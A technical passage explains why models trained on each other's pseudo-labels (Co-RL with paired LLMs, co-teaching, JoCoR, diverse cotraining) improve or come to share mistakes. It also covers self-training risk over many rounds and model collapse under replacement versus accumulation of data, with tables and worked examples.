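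If *A* starts at 0.7 instead, the sum is 0.9. *A* still favours the right answer and would have reached it alone. But it is less certain than *B*, so it changes faster and its votes are less reliable. *A* therefore initially falls more than twice as fast as *B* rises. When *A* drops to 0.5, *B* has reached only about 0.24, and both then fall to 0, so pairing the models makes *A* wrong without correcting *B*.

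Pairing enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right, as Yang and colleagues stress, but it equally enlarges the set from which both end up wrong. If every combination of starting probabilities were equally likely, average final accuracy would be 50% with or without pairing. Pairing helps when the models disagree and the correct one tends to be more certain.

In one example, the two models' probabilities of answering correctly are 0.9 and 0.2 on half of the problems and 0.2 and 0.9 on the rest. Accuracy would settle at 50% if the models trained separately and at 100% if they trained together. With 0.7 in place of 0.9, separate training would still give 50%, but joint training would give 0%.

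The equations treat all wrong answers as one, which often makes both kinds of training look more dangerous than they are. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. The equations count this model as favouring the wrong answer because its errors total 60%, but the right answer will usually win the vote. Similarly, *B* can lead *A* into an error only if *A* sometimes gives the same wrong answer as *B*. Otherwise, none of *A*'s solutions earns a reward when *B* votes for that answer, and *A* doesn't change. The equations also treat each problem separately, but training a real model on one problem changes its answers to others.

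### What happened in the experiments

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of openly available models, each combining a Qwen model from Alibaba with a Llama model from Meta. The models in one pair had about 3 billion parameters each, and those in the other had 7 and 8 billion. They were trained on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, without the answers, and each model generated 12 solutions per problem. In the full version of the method, one model in each pair received a rephrased copy of every problem.

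The table shows average percentage scores on seven benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in programming and one in science). The self-rewarding column gives each model's best score from four methods. These methods reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, being confident, or being consistent with a modified version of itself.

| Model | Before training | Best self-rewarding method | True labels | Co-RL, full version |
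|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

Co-RL improves on the starting models by 3.0 to 7.9 points. Self-rewarding achieves most of that improvement, and Co-RL beats it by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

Co-RL also averages 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than training on true labels in all four cases. More accurate labels can't be the reason, since pseudo-labels are at best as accurate as true ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, true labels gave better results on five of the seven benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Co-RL's average is higher for that model only because of the science benchmark, where it scored 31.3 against 24.2.

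Before any training, Yang and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to 12 pairs of models and took one answer per problem from each model. In pairs from different families, exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of the problems. In pairs from the same family, or two runs of the same model, the figure was 19% to 25%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from random sampling, and pairing models from different families added roughly 5 to 10 points.

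Even models from different families made errors that were far from independent. The two 3-billion-parameter models were both wrong on 37% of the problems, compared with at most 28% if their errors had been independent and their average accuracy the same. But they gave the same wrong answer on only 2.4% of the problems, so most of these joint errors would have shown up as disagreements.

The differences persisted through training to varying degrees. The table shows how often the two models' majority answers matched at the end, averaged over the four models in the main comparison.

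| Source of the reward | Final agreement |
|---|---:|
| The model itself | 100% |
| A second model from the same family | 79.8% |
| A model from a different family | 68.4% |
| A different family, with rephrased problems | 60.4% |

Average accuracy rose from 47.9% when models rewarded themselves to 49.8% with the full method, as agreement fell. Across the 12 two-model runs, lower agreement went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.88). Disagreement alone is probably not enough, because a partner that answered at random would often disagree but provide no useful training signal.

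A weaker partner can still be useful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained together with Qwen2.5-3B, which also improved, from 42.1% to 47.8%. When the 3B model only supplied rewards, the 7B model reached 55.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B as its partner, Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2%. The Llama model had also started well below Qwen2.5-7B, but its mistakes overlapped less with Qwen's.

When models were rewarded for matching their own majority answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in training and Llama-3.1-8B's declined steadily. The cross-family pair remained stable, and at the end both of its models scored about 22 points higher than their self-rewarding counterparts on 500 MATH test problems. Loss of diversity during training matters in both kinds of loop, but the pair avoided its worst effects in these runs.

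Yang and colleagues also tried groups of three models arranged in a ring, each rewarding the next. All five models tested this way improved. In eight tests with models that process images as well as text, Co-RL raised average scores by 1.6 to 4.4 points and beat majority-vote self-rewarding in six.

Co-RL trains two models, so it uses about twice as much computation as self-rewarding on one. To check whether this explained the gains, Yang and colleagues trained both members of each pair separately with majority-vote self-rewarding. They then compared the results by voting over eight answers per test question, either all from a single model or four from each model in a pair. For the language models, this test covered only the three mathematics benchmarks.

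| Models tested | Trained separately | Trained with Co-RL | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 59.9 | +10.1 |
| The two combined | 64.9 | 66.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 63.6 | +3.1 |
| The two combined | 69.7 | 72.3 | +2.6 |

The image-and-text pairs gained 2.1 and 3.1 points when combined. Neither the extra computation nor the combined voting therefore accounts for the whole advantage.

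In both pairs, the weaker Llama model gained more than its Qwen partner. Most of Llama-3.2-3B's 10.1-point gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the separately trained version did unusually badly. It scored 65.7%, compared with 77.9% for the same method in the main experiment. Qwen2.5-3B gained 4.0 points on the MATH test problems but lost 0.8 on GSM8K and 2.4 on AMC, a set of competition problems, so it gained almost nothing overall from its weaker partner.

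## Why do two models trained on each other come to share their mistakes?

A second model is useful because its mistakes differ from the first model's. But when each model trains to reproduce the other's labels, those differences gradually disappear.

### What a fall in disagreement can mean

When there are only two classes and two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding their error rates counts every disagreement once and every shared error twice, so

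shared error = (error of A + error of B − disagreement) / 2

Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of examples and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of examples and share an error on 4%. After some rounds of training, they disagree on only 10%. If each model is now wrong on 6% of examples, they share an error on 1%, and the training has worked. If each is still wrong on 20%, they share an error on 15%, and have mostly copied each other's mistakes. Disagreement can be measured without labels, but it can't distinguish these cases because it is 10% in both. In both cases, the models also have less to learn from each other because they disagree less often.

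### Why improvement stops

Wang and Zhou's 2017 condition for improvement in the first round extends to later rounds. In the first round, the student's disagreement with its labeller, minus the labeller's error rate, must exceed half of the student's starting error rate. In later rounds, this difference must exceed the same threshold on average over all the earlier versions of the labeller.

Even two models with independent errors can't meet this condition forever. If both start with an error rate of 10%, they disagree on 18% of examples, and the condition requires more than 15%. As the student improves, it disagrees less with the original labeller. When its error rate reaches 6.25%, they disagree on exactly 15% of examples and the guarantee ends, though the student may still improve. For independent views and starting error rates of up to one in six, Wang and Zhou show that the guarantee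 can last until the errors have fallen to between half and three quarters of their starting values.

On average, training a student on a labeller's predictions doesn't increase its disagreement with that labeller. The two models therefore need to differ substantially from the start.

Wang and Zhou's convergence theorem describes what happens after many rounds of training. Each round adds the same number of pseudo-labels to a growing training set, so each new batch matters less. After enough rounds, with high probability, the classifiers' predictions barely change, and the disagreement between them settles too. They converge on the rule that best fits the accumulated labels, including the wrong ones. Wang and Zhou add that the disagreement will fall close to zero, at which point the loop has turned into self-training. However, the theorem shows only that the disagreement settles at some level,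 and its proof assumes that the mix of labels in the training set settles as well.

Disagreement between the two classifiers can rise before it falls. In Wang and Zhou's experiments on the web-page data, averaged over 100 runs, it rose for the first several rounds when the classifiers started with 12 labelled pages. Each classifier had learned so little from those pages that the first pseudo-labels helped it develop its own rules. On three other datasets, Wang and Zhou paired different learning algorithms on the same features. Error rates levelled off in the cases where disagreement did, and in the others both were still falling. They also trained one algorithm with each of two partners on the page text, and it improved more with the partner it disagreed with more often.

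### Co-teaching and two opposite repairs

The two networks in co-teaching, a method from 2018, differ only in the random weights they start with. They have the same design and train on the same images with the same noisy labels. Han and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after corrupting the labels in two ways. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Pair noise changes labels from a given class to the same neighbouring class each time, which makes the error systematic. The table gives accuracy on test images, averaged over the last ten passes through the data. The middle column shows self-paced MentorNet, in which a single network selects its own low-loss examples.

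| Wrong labels | No selection | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20%, symmetric | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 50%, symmetric | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, pair | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting low-loss examples, which a single network can do. Adding a second network gains about one point or less with symmetric noise and almost seven with pair noise, although the single network's results with pair noise varied considerably between runs.

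This advantage depends on the networks staying different. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the distance between the two networks' output probabilities during training on MNIST and found that it shrank steadily under co-teaching. Once two networks give nearly the same outputs, they select nearly the same examples, and co-teaching works like a single network selecting its own examples.

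Co-teaching+ adds a step to ordinary co-teaching that kept the two networks from becoming alike. Both networks first predict the class of every image in a batch, and the method discards the images on which they agree. Each network then selects its lowest-loss examples from the remainder for the other to train on. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Co-teaching+ raised accuracy over ordinary co-teaching from 45.6% to 47.7% with 20% symmetric noise and from 37.1% to 41.2% with 50%. With 45% pair noise, ordinary co-teaching did slightly better, at 27.4% against 26.5%.

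Training only on disagreements has a drawback, because wrong labels are common among them. Han and colleagues had already made this objection to Decoupling, an earlier method that trains on disagreements without selecting examples by loss. They pointed out that wrong labels occur throughout the data, including where the networks disagree. Memorisation can make the disagreements noisier than the rest of the data.

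Suppose, for illustration, that a two-class dataset has 1,000 labelled images and 200 of the labels are wrong. Each network predicts the given label for 95% of the correctly labelled images. Each has memorised 30% of the wrong labels and classifies the other mislabelled images correctly. If the networks behave independently, they disagree on 76 correctly labelled images and 84 mislabelled ones. Mislabelled images make up 20% of the dataset but more than half of the disagreements.

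Selecting by loss doesn't solve this, because a network has a low loss on any label it has memorised. Where the two networks disagree, *A* matches the given label on 38 correctly labelled images that *B* gets wrong, and training on these helps *B*. But *A* also matches the given label on 42 mislabelled images that *B* had classified correctly. *A*'s loss is just as low on these, and training on them teaches *B* the wrong labels.

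JoCoR, a method from 2020, instead pushes the networks to agree. It trains both on a joint loss that includes a penalty for differing predictions, and it keeps the examples on which this loss is small. The networks don't select examples for each other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared all three methods in *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?*. The first five rows of the table give average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten passes. The last row gives figures from JoCoR's own paper for Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs of clothes with naturally occurring label errors.

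| Data and wrong labels | No selection | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 65.0% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 45.1% | 69.4% | 51.1% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 15.4% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair | 70.7% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 44.1% | 52.8% | 41.3% | 45.1% |
| Clothing1M | 64.7% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 69.8% |

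Here Co-teaching+ does worse than co-teaching in every row, whereas Yu and colleagues found it better on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Co-teaching+ declines late in training. With 40% symmetric noise, both methods peaked at about 72%, but Co-teaching+ then lost 21 points, while co-teaching lost fewer than three. One would expect this if the networks start passing each other memorised labels. Liu and colleagues also suggest that Co-teaching+ runs short of usable examples when many labels are wrong.

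JoCoR has the highest accuracy in five of the six rows. In the other, with 45% pair noise, it barely improves on training with no selection. Agreement is least informative there, because nearly half the examples in each class have the same wrong label, which both networks can easily learn. But JoCoR did slightly better than co-teaching with the same noise on MNIST, at 90.2% against 88.4%, so it doesn't always fail at this noise level.

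Liu and colleagues conclude that some disagreement between the networks is necessary but too much is harmful. In their co-teaching runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose and then fell as the networks' predictions diverged more. This is only a correlation, and divergence also changes during training. Their method penalises the networks when their weights get too close. It beat the other three methods in all five CIFAR-10 settings, with 64.2% accuracy in the hardest pair-noise case. But it also corrects the labels during training, so we can't attribute the gain to the penalty alone.

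### Different designs, inputs and weights

Networks that produce pseudo-labels for each other have the same problem. In *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel in an image. They measured how similar two networks were by the share of pixels on which their predictions matched. Networks that shared all but their final layers agreed the most. Adding a third network also increased agreement, since each network was then trained to match two others. Agreement was much lower when the networks had different designs or received different inputs, as it was for the language models from different families in Co-RL.

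The table shows results on the PASCAL VOC photographs, with 331 labelled images and more than 10,000 unlabelled ones. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. SegFormer is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Where a row has two scores, each belongs to one model in the pair. The last column shows results with heavy distortions added to the training images.

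| Networks trained together | Basic training | With heavy distortions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two ResNet50s sharing most layers | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| Three ResNet50s | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Two ResNet50s | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| Two ResNet50s, different inputs | 69.5 and 69.0 | 71.9 and 72.0 |
| Two SegFormers | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| One ResNet50 and one SegFormer | 71.6 and 71.0 | 74.9 and 74.9 |

In basic training, the pair with shared layers did worse than a ResNet50 trained on only the 331 labelled images, which scored 61.2 with no pseudo-labels. Heavy distortions nearly closed the gap between that pair and two separate networks.

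In the pair with different inputs, one network received ordinary colour values and the other received the same image as spatial frequencies, in a form similar to the one used in JPEG files. Two networks that both used frequencies scored 65.3 in basic training, about the same as two that both used colours. Since neither input is better alone, the gain of almost four points must come from combining them. The two inputs are far from independent in Blum and Mitchell's sense, because the frequencies are computed from the same photograph, but they still lead the networks to learn different features.

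Pairing two different network designs helps less than it first appears. ResNet50 gains a lot from a SegFormer partner, but SegFormer is the better network to begin with. With 331 or 662 labelled images, both members of the mixed pair scored within 0.6 points of two SegFormers trained together. Li and colleagues also tested one-way teaching, in which an already trained SegFormer labelled images for a ResNet50. This raised the ResNet50's score from 70.3 to 74.1, and their full two-way method reached 75.2. The two-way method also gave each network different inputs and distortions, so the extra 1.1 points may not come from teaching in both directions.

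Two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each learned from its own pseudo-labels and from the other's most confident ones. Their pseudo-labels matched more and more often as training went on, while their weights remained far apart.

The distance between the two networks' weights is weak evidence that the networks can still complement each other, although Yao and colleagues take it as a sign that they can. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can change the weights a great deal without changing any prediction, and whether the networks share mistakes depends only on their predictions. The penalty that Liu and colleagues use has the same weakness, because networks can satisfy it without making different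 predictions.

CLS also gives each image a second label, the class it is least likely to belong to. The two networks continued to disagree about these labels. But once a network is sure that a picture shows a ship, its choice of the least likely class among the other nine may be almost arbitrary.

With every other part of the method in place, adding the second network still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% with 40 true labels and from 96.0% to 96.3% with 4,000. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 53.4% to 55.9% with 400 labels. Accuracy fell when Yao and colleagues gave the partner's labels at least twice the usual weight.

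### Models that train on a shared pool of outputs

Models can also influence each other without an organised loop, when developers collect training text from a web that contains other models' outputs. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied this case in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?* In their setup, each model starts with shared public data and its own private data. In every later round, all the models add generated data to a common pool, and each model trains on a mixture of the pool and its original data.

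Two numbers set the mixture. The share of generated data is α. The rest is original data, of which β is private and 1 − β public. With two models and α = β = 0.5, a quarter of the training data is private, a quarter is public, a quarter comes from the model itself and a quarter from the other model. (The paper's text describes β as the public share in one place, but its equations and experiments use it as the private share.)

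The theory covers linear regression, in which a model estimates one coefficient for each feature. Vu and colleagues assume that all the original data follow the same true coefficients, with only random noise added. A model can still start out biased, meaning wrong on average, if its data contain no information about some coefficient. With α, β and the generated inputs held constant,

bias after t rounds = Qᵗ × starting bias

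The matrix *Q* describes how much each model's previous estimate contributes, through the pool, to every model's next estimate. The bias vanishes under two conditions. Each model's combined training data must contain information about every coefficient, and repeated multiplication by *Q* must shrink any starting bias to zero. The second condition fails when α = 1, which means the models discard all the original data.

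In a small example, models *A* and *B* each estimate two coefficients whose true values are both 1. *A*'s private data cover only the first coefficient and *B*'s only the second. There is no public data, and both models generate data about both coefficients. *A* initially estimates the second coefficient as 0, and after that it can only use the average of the two models' previous estimates. *B* does the same when α = 1, but when α = 0.5 it gives its own real data equal weight. The table shows how far each model's estimate of the second coefficient is from the truth on average.

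| Round | A, α = 0.5 | B, α = 0.5 | A, α = 1 | B, α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.5, *A* learns from *B*'s private data through *B*'s predictions, without ever receiving the data. *B* picks up part of *A*'s error in the first round, but *B*'s real data then pull both models back towards the truth. With α = 1, the models agree on average after one round, but on the wrong value, and random errors build up from round to round.

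The theorem assumes the original data are right on average, so it does not rule out errors from wrong labels. With α = 0.5, if *B*'s private data gave a second coefficient of 1.2, both models would settle at 1.2. *A* would learn *B*'s systematic error the same way it learned the correct value.

Vu and colleagues then ran experiments with language models. In one, they trained two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The first copy's private data were science questions, and the second's were school mathematics problems. Both used text from books as public data. Each copy went through 15 rounds with β = 0.5. The table shows the loss on test questions, where lower is better.

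| Model and test | Start | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When trained without generated data, each model got worse at the other's subject. When half the data was generated, both improved at the other's subject and got almost no worse at their own. When all of it was generated, the mathematics model lost much of its advantage in mathematics. This decline is related to model collapse, which is seen when a single model trains on its own output. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama and a smaller model called OPT showed much the same pattern.

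The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the two models' outputs into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar these were, with 1 as the maximum. With α = 0.5, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science, from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the book text. With α = 0, similarity fell on the two private subjects and rose only on the books, which both models had trained on. Some of the added similarity must reflect what the models correctly learned from each other. Vu and colleagues didn't count how often both models gave the same wrong answer, so we can't tell how much of the added similarity comes from shared mistakes.

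## What happens to accuracy over many rounds?

In the simplest theory, accuracy improves for a few rounds and then declines. The early rounds remove random errors from noisy starting labels, and the later ones gradually erase what the first model had learned correctly. How far accuracy falls depends mainly on whether true labels stay in the training data.

### Removing noise and losing signal

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed a single sequence of linear models in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*. The first model trains on *n* examples with noisy true labels. Each later model comes from a refit, in which they draw *n* new inputs, label them with the previous model's predictions and fit a new model from scratch.

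The inputs have *p* features, and *p* is larger than *n*, so many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The *n* inputs constrain the coefficients in only *n* of *p* directions, so a refit keeps the part of the old coefficients that lies in those directions and sets the rest to zero. Each refit is therefore a projection, and its directions are random because the inputs are new each time.

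Noise in the coefficients points in no particular direction, so if *p* is twice *n*, each refit keeps about half of the noise's squared size, and about an eighth is left after three refits. The signal, meaning the true coefficients, survives much better if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot, because almost any sample of inputs will reveal that direction.

Refitting on the same inputs would leave the coefficients unchanged, because they already lie in the directions those inputs cover. The coefficients would also stay the same if there were more examples than features, because the inputs would then cover every direction.

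### The formulas and a worked example

Wu, Yang and Sun give exact formulas for a "spiked" model, in which the inputs have variance *s* in one direction and 1 in all the others. The signal lies entirely in the high-variance direction and has squared length *r*². The noise in the original labels has variance *σ*², and *τ* stands for *p*/*n* − 1. The risk is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the true, noise-free value for a new input. When *n* and *p* are large, the risk after *t* refits is B_t + V_t, where

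B_t = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

V_0 = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)²

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τr²s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

B_t is the systematic error. Every fit, including the first, keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal, so the predictions are too close to zero and get closer with each fit. V_t is the random error. Each refit divides the old random error by 1 + τ and adds a little more, because the random directions never line up exactly with the signal.

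The table uses s = 25, τ = 1 and r² = σ² = 1.

| Refits | Signal kept | Systematic error | Random error | Risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 96% | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.793 | 0.119 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 79% | 1.099 | 0.084 | 1.183 |

The risk is lowest here after two refits, and after five it is higher than it was at the start. With endless refitting, it would approach 25, the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

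The best number of refits depends on how noisy the original labels were. If σ² is 4 instead of 1, three refits are best, and they cut the risk from 4.07 to 1.09. If σ² is 0.1, even the first refit raises the risk, from 0.17 to 0.24.

A falling risk doesn't always mean that the model is learning. With s = 1, there is no high-variance direction to preserve the signal, so it fades as fast as the noise, and the risk moves in only one direction. With the other values as in the table, the risk falls from 1.5 towards 1, which is again the risk of always predicting zero. The refits reduce the risk only because the first model did worse than always predicting zero.

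If the signal has several parts, the weak ones disappear first. With τ = 1, a part in a direction with variance 2 keeps two thirds of its size at each fit, so 30% is left after the first fit and two refits, compared with 89% for the part in the table. This is another way average accuracy can improve while a model gets worse on less common patterns.

Wu, Yang and Sun saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a first network on 10,000 images after replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. Each of four later networks started from scratch and trained on new images labelled by the network before it. With 40% wrong labels, the test error fell from 47.7% for the first network to 43.6% for the third, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% wrong labels, the error was still falling at the fifth network.

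The theory leaves out several things that matter in a real loop. It covers a single line of models trained on every pseudo-label, with no selection by confidence and no true labels after the first fit. The only systematic error it includes is the fading of the signal, so it doesn't account for a model learning a false pattern and spreading it, as the page classifier did with "handouts".

### Choosing when to stop

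In practice, nobody knows *s* or *σ*², so the formulas can't directly determine the number of refits. Held-out labelled examples would show when to stop, but labels are scarce. Wu, Yang and Sun propose a method called iterated generalised cross-validation, which reuses the first model's training examples.

The difficulty is leakage. The first model adapted to those labels, and its successors inherit part of that adaptation, so their errors on the same examples look too small. The method estimates how much too small. For one labelled example, let e_0 be the first model's error and e_t the error of the model after *t* refits. Let h_t be the amount by which that later model's prediction for an example changes when the example's original label changes by one unit, averaged over the examples. Then

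estimated squared error after t refits = average of (e_t + M_t · e_0)², with M_t = h_t/(1 − h_0)

The sum in brackets approximates the error the later model would have made if the first model had never trained on that example. Suppose the label is 3.0, the first model predicts 2.8, and the later model predicts 2.5. Their errors are 0.2 and 0.5. If h_0 = 0.6 and h_t = 0.3, then M_t = 0.75 and the corrected error is 0.65.

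The user computes this average for each number of refits and chooses the number that gives the lowest average. Wu, Yang and Sun prove that, as *n* and *p* grow, the estimate approaches the true risk plus σ². The σ² is the same for every *t*, so it doesn't change which *t* gives the lowest value. If the first model fits every label exactly, e_0 is 0 and M_t is infinite, so they use the limiting value instead.

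The proof requires the later inputs to be independent of the original labelled data. A loop that keeps only confident pseudo-labels violates this requirement, because the original labels influence which inputs stay in training. The guarantee doesn't apply to such a loop, though the rule could still be a useful guide.

### Replacing real data or keeping it

Research on model collapse covers a closely related case, in which models generate their own training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of this process, one in which each new batch of generated data replaces all earlier data and one in which the batches accumulate alongside the original real data.

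Their theory also uses linear regression, but with more examples than features, so refitting by itself loses no signal. The damage comes from new random noise in every batch of generated labels. With *d* features and *N* examples per batch, the first model's error is v = σ²d/(N − d − 1). The *k*-th model in the line has an error of

k · v if each batch replaces the last, and

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) · v if the batches accumulate.

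The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the coefficients 1/*i* as much as it would if that batch were the only data, so the resulting squared error is 1/*i*² as large.

Keeping old data also makes the training set larger, which could explain the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each training set contains only newly generated data but is as large as the accumulated set would be. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which has no upper limit. The table gives the errors for all three cases as multiples of *v*.

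| Model in the line | Replace | Replace, with growing sets | Accumulate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulating the data limits the harm, but no later model in this theory is better than the first, because the generated labels contain no new information about the truth and the first fit has no excess noise that a projection could remove.

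These figures are averages over many imagined runs, but a developer usually carries out only one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define collapse by its probability in a single run. For linear regression, both approaches give the same answer. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, with probability one, the error grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation.

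Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. The loss on test stories rose steadily when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. Larger sets of purely generated stories slowed the rise in loss but didn't stop it. For a model of human faces, the error still rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

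Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the replacement setting "highly unrealistic" for large language models, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and some disputes arise because researchers use different definitions. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth model and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) cited the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

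Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to grow without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare kinds of data. In a middle case they discuss, where data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size, test loss seemed to stabilise, though no one had proved this when they wrote. By contrast, they quote Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold that collapse generally persists unless the generated share of the data shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues count any lasting loss of performance as critical, a much stricter standard than unlimited growth in error.

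The objection about realism is weaker for a deliberate two-model loop, where the designer decides what to keep and can phase out the real data altogether, as Xia and colleagues did. Replacing pseudo-labels also has an advantage in co-training, because later labels may be more accurate and a loop that never discards the early ones keeps their mistakes. The regression theory doesn't capture this advantage because its oldest labels are the most accurate, so keeping them is always better. A sensible compromise is to keep the true labels permanently and replace the pseudo-labels.

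### How much real data to mix in

Some loops receive new true labels in every round. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, found that when each round has equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight for the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62.

A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose the task is to estimate a single average. Each round combines a new real batch, with weight *w*, and an equally large batch generated from the previous estimate, with weight 1 − *w*. If one real batch alone gives an estimate with variance *v*, the variance eventually settles at

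v · [w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

| Weight on real data | Long-run variance |
|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 1.00 v |
| 0.80 | 0.71 v |
| 0.62 | 0.62 v |
| 0.50 | 0.67 v |
| 0.33 | 1.00 v |
| 0.20 | 1.89 v |

Generated data help in this example as long as their weight is below two thirds. They help because they preserve some information from earlier real batches. Keeping all of those batches would work better still, since the variance would then fall towards zero.

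*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) extends the analysis to models with more parameters than training examples. For models that fit their training data exactly, the best share of real data again approaches 0.62 under fairly general conditions. For ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, it is at least one half in the cases studied. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), which covers a single round, test error first falls and then rises as the share of generated data grows. The best share of generated data depends on how closely they resemble the real data.

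The figure of 0.62 is a poor target for a loop with a small, fixed set of true labels. Those labels add no new information after the first round, and weighting them too heavily can increase the error, as it did in the experiments by Arazo and colleagues.

### When the inputs keep changing

Errors can also build up because the inputs change from round to round, as when a problem-writer produces harder and harder problems. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied this in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, using portraits of American high-school seniors. They trained a model to classify the portraits by gender on 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

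Self-training directly on the newest photographs raised the accuracy to 77%. Kumar and colleagues then used 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years in between. The model labelled the oldest of these, a new model trained on those labels and labelled the next oldest, and so on towards the present. This raised the accuracy to 84%. Each step was small enough for the current model to label most of the next photographs correctly.

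Their theory covers linear classifiers that separate two classes with a margin, which is a gap between the boundary and the examples. Let *m* be the furthest that any example moves in one step, as a fraction of this margin. If *m* is below 1, then

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − m) · old loss + best possible loss + sampling error

The factor is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially. With m = 0.2, the factor is 2.5. If the initial loss is 1% and unlabelled data are unlimited, the bound reaches 39% after three steps and passes 100% after five. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially, up to one half. But the loss stays at zero if the classes are perfectly separable, the first model has no loss and unlabelled data are unlimited.

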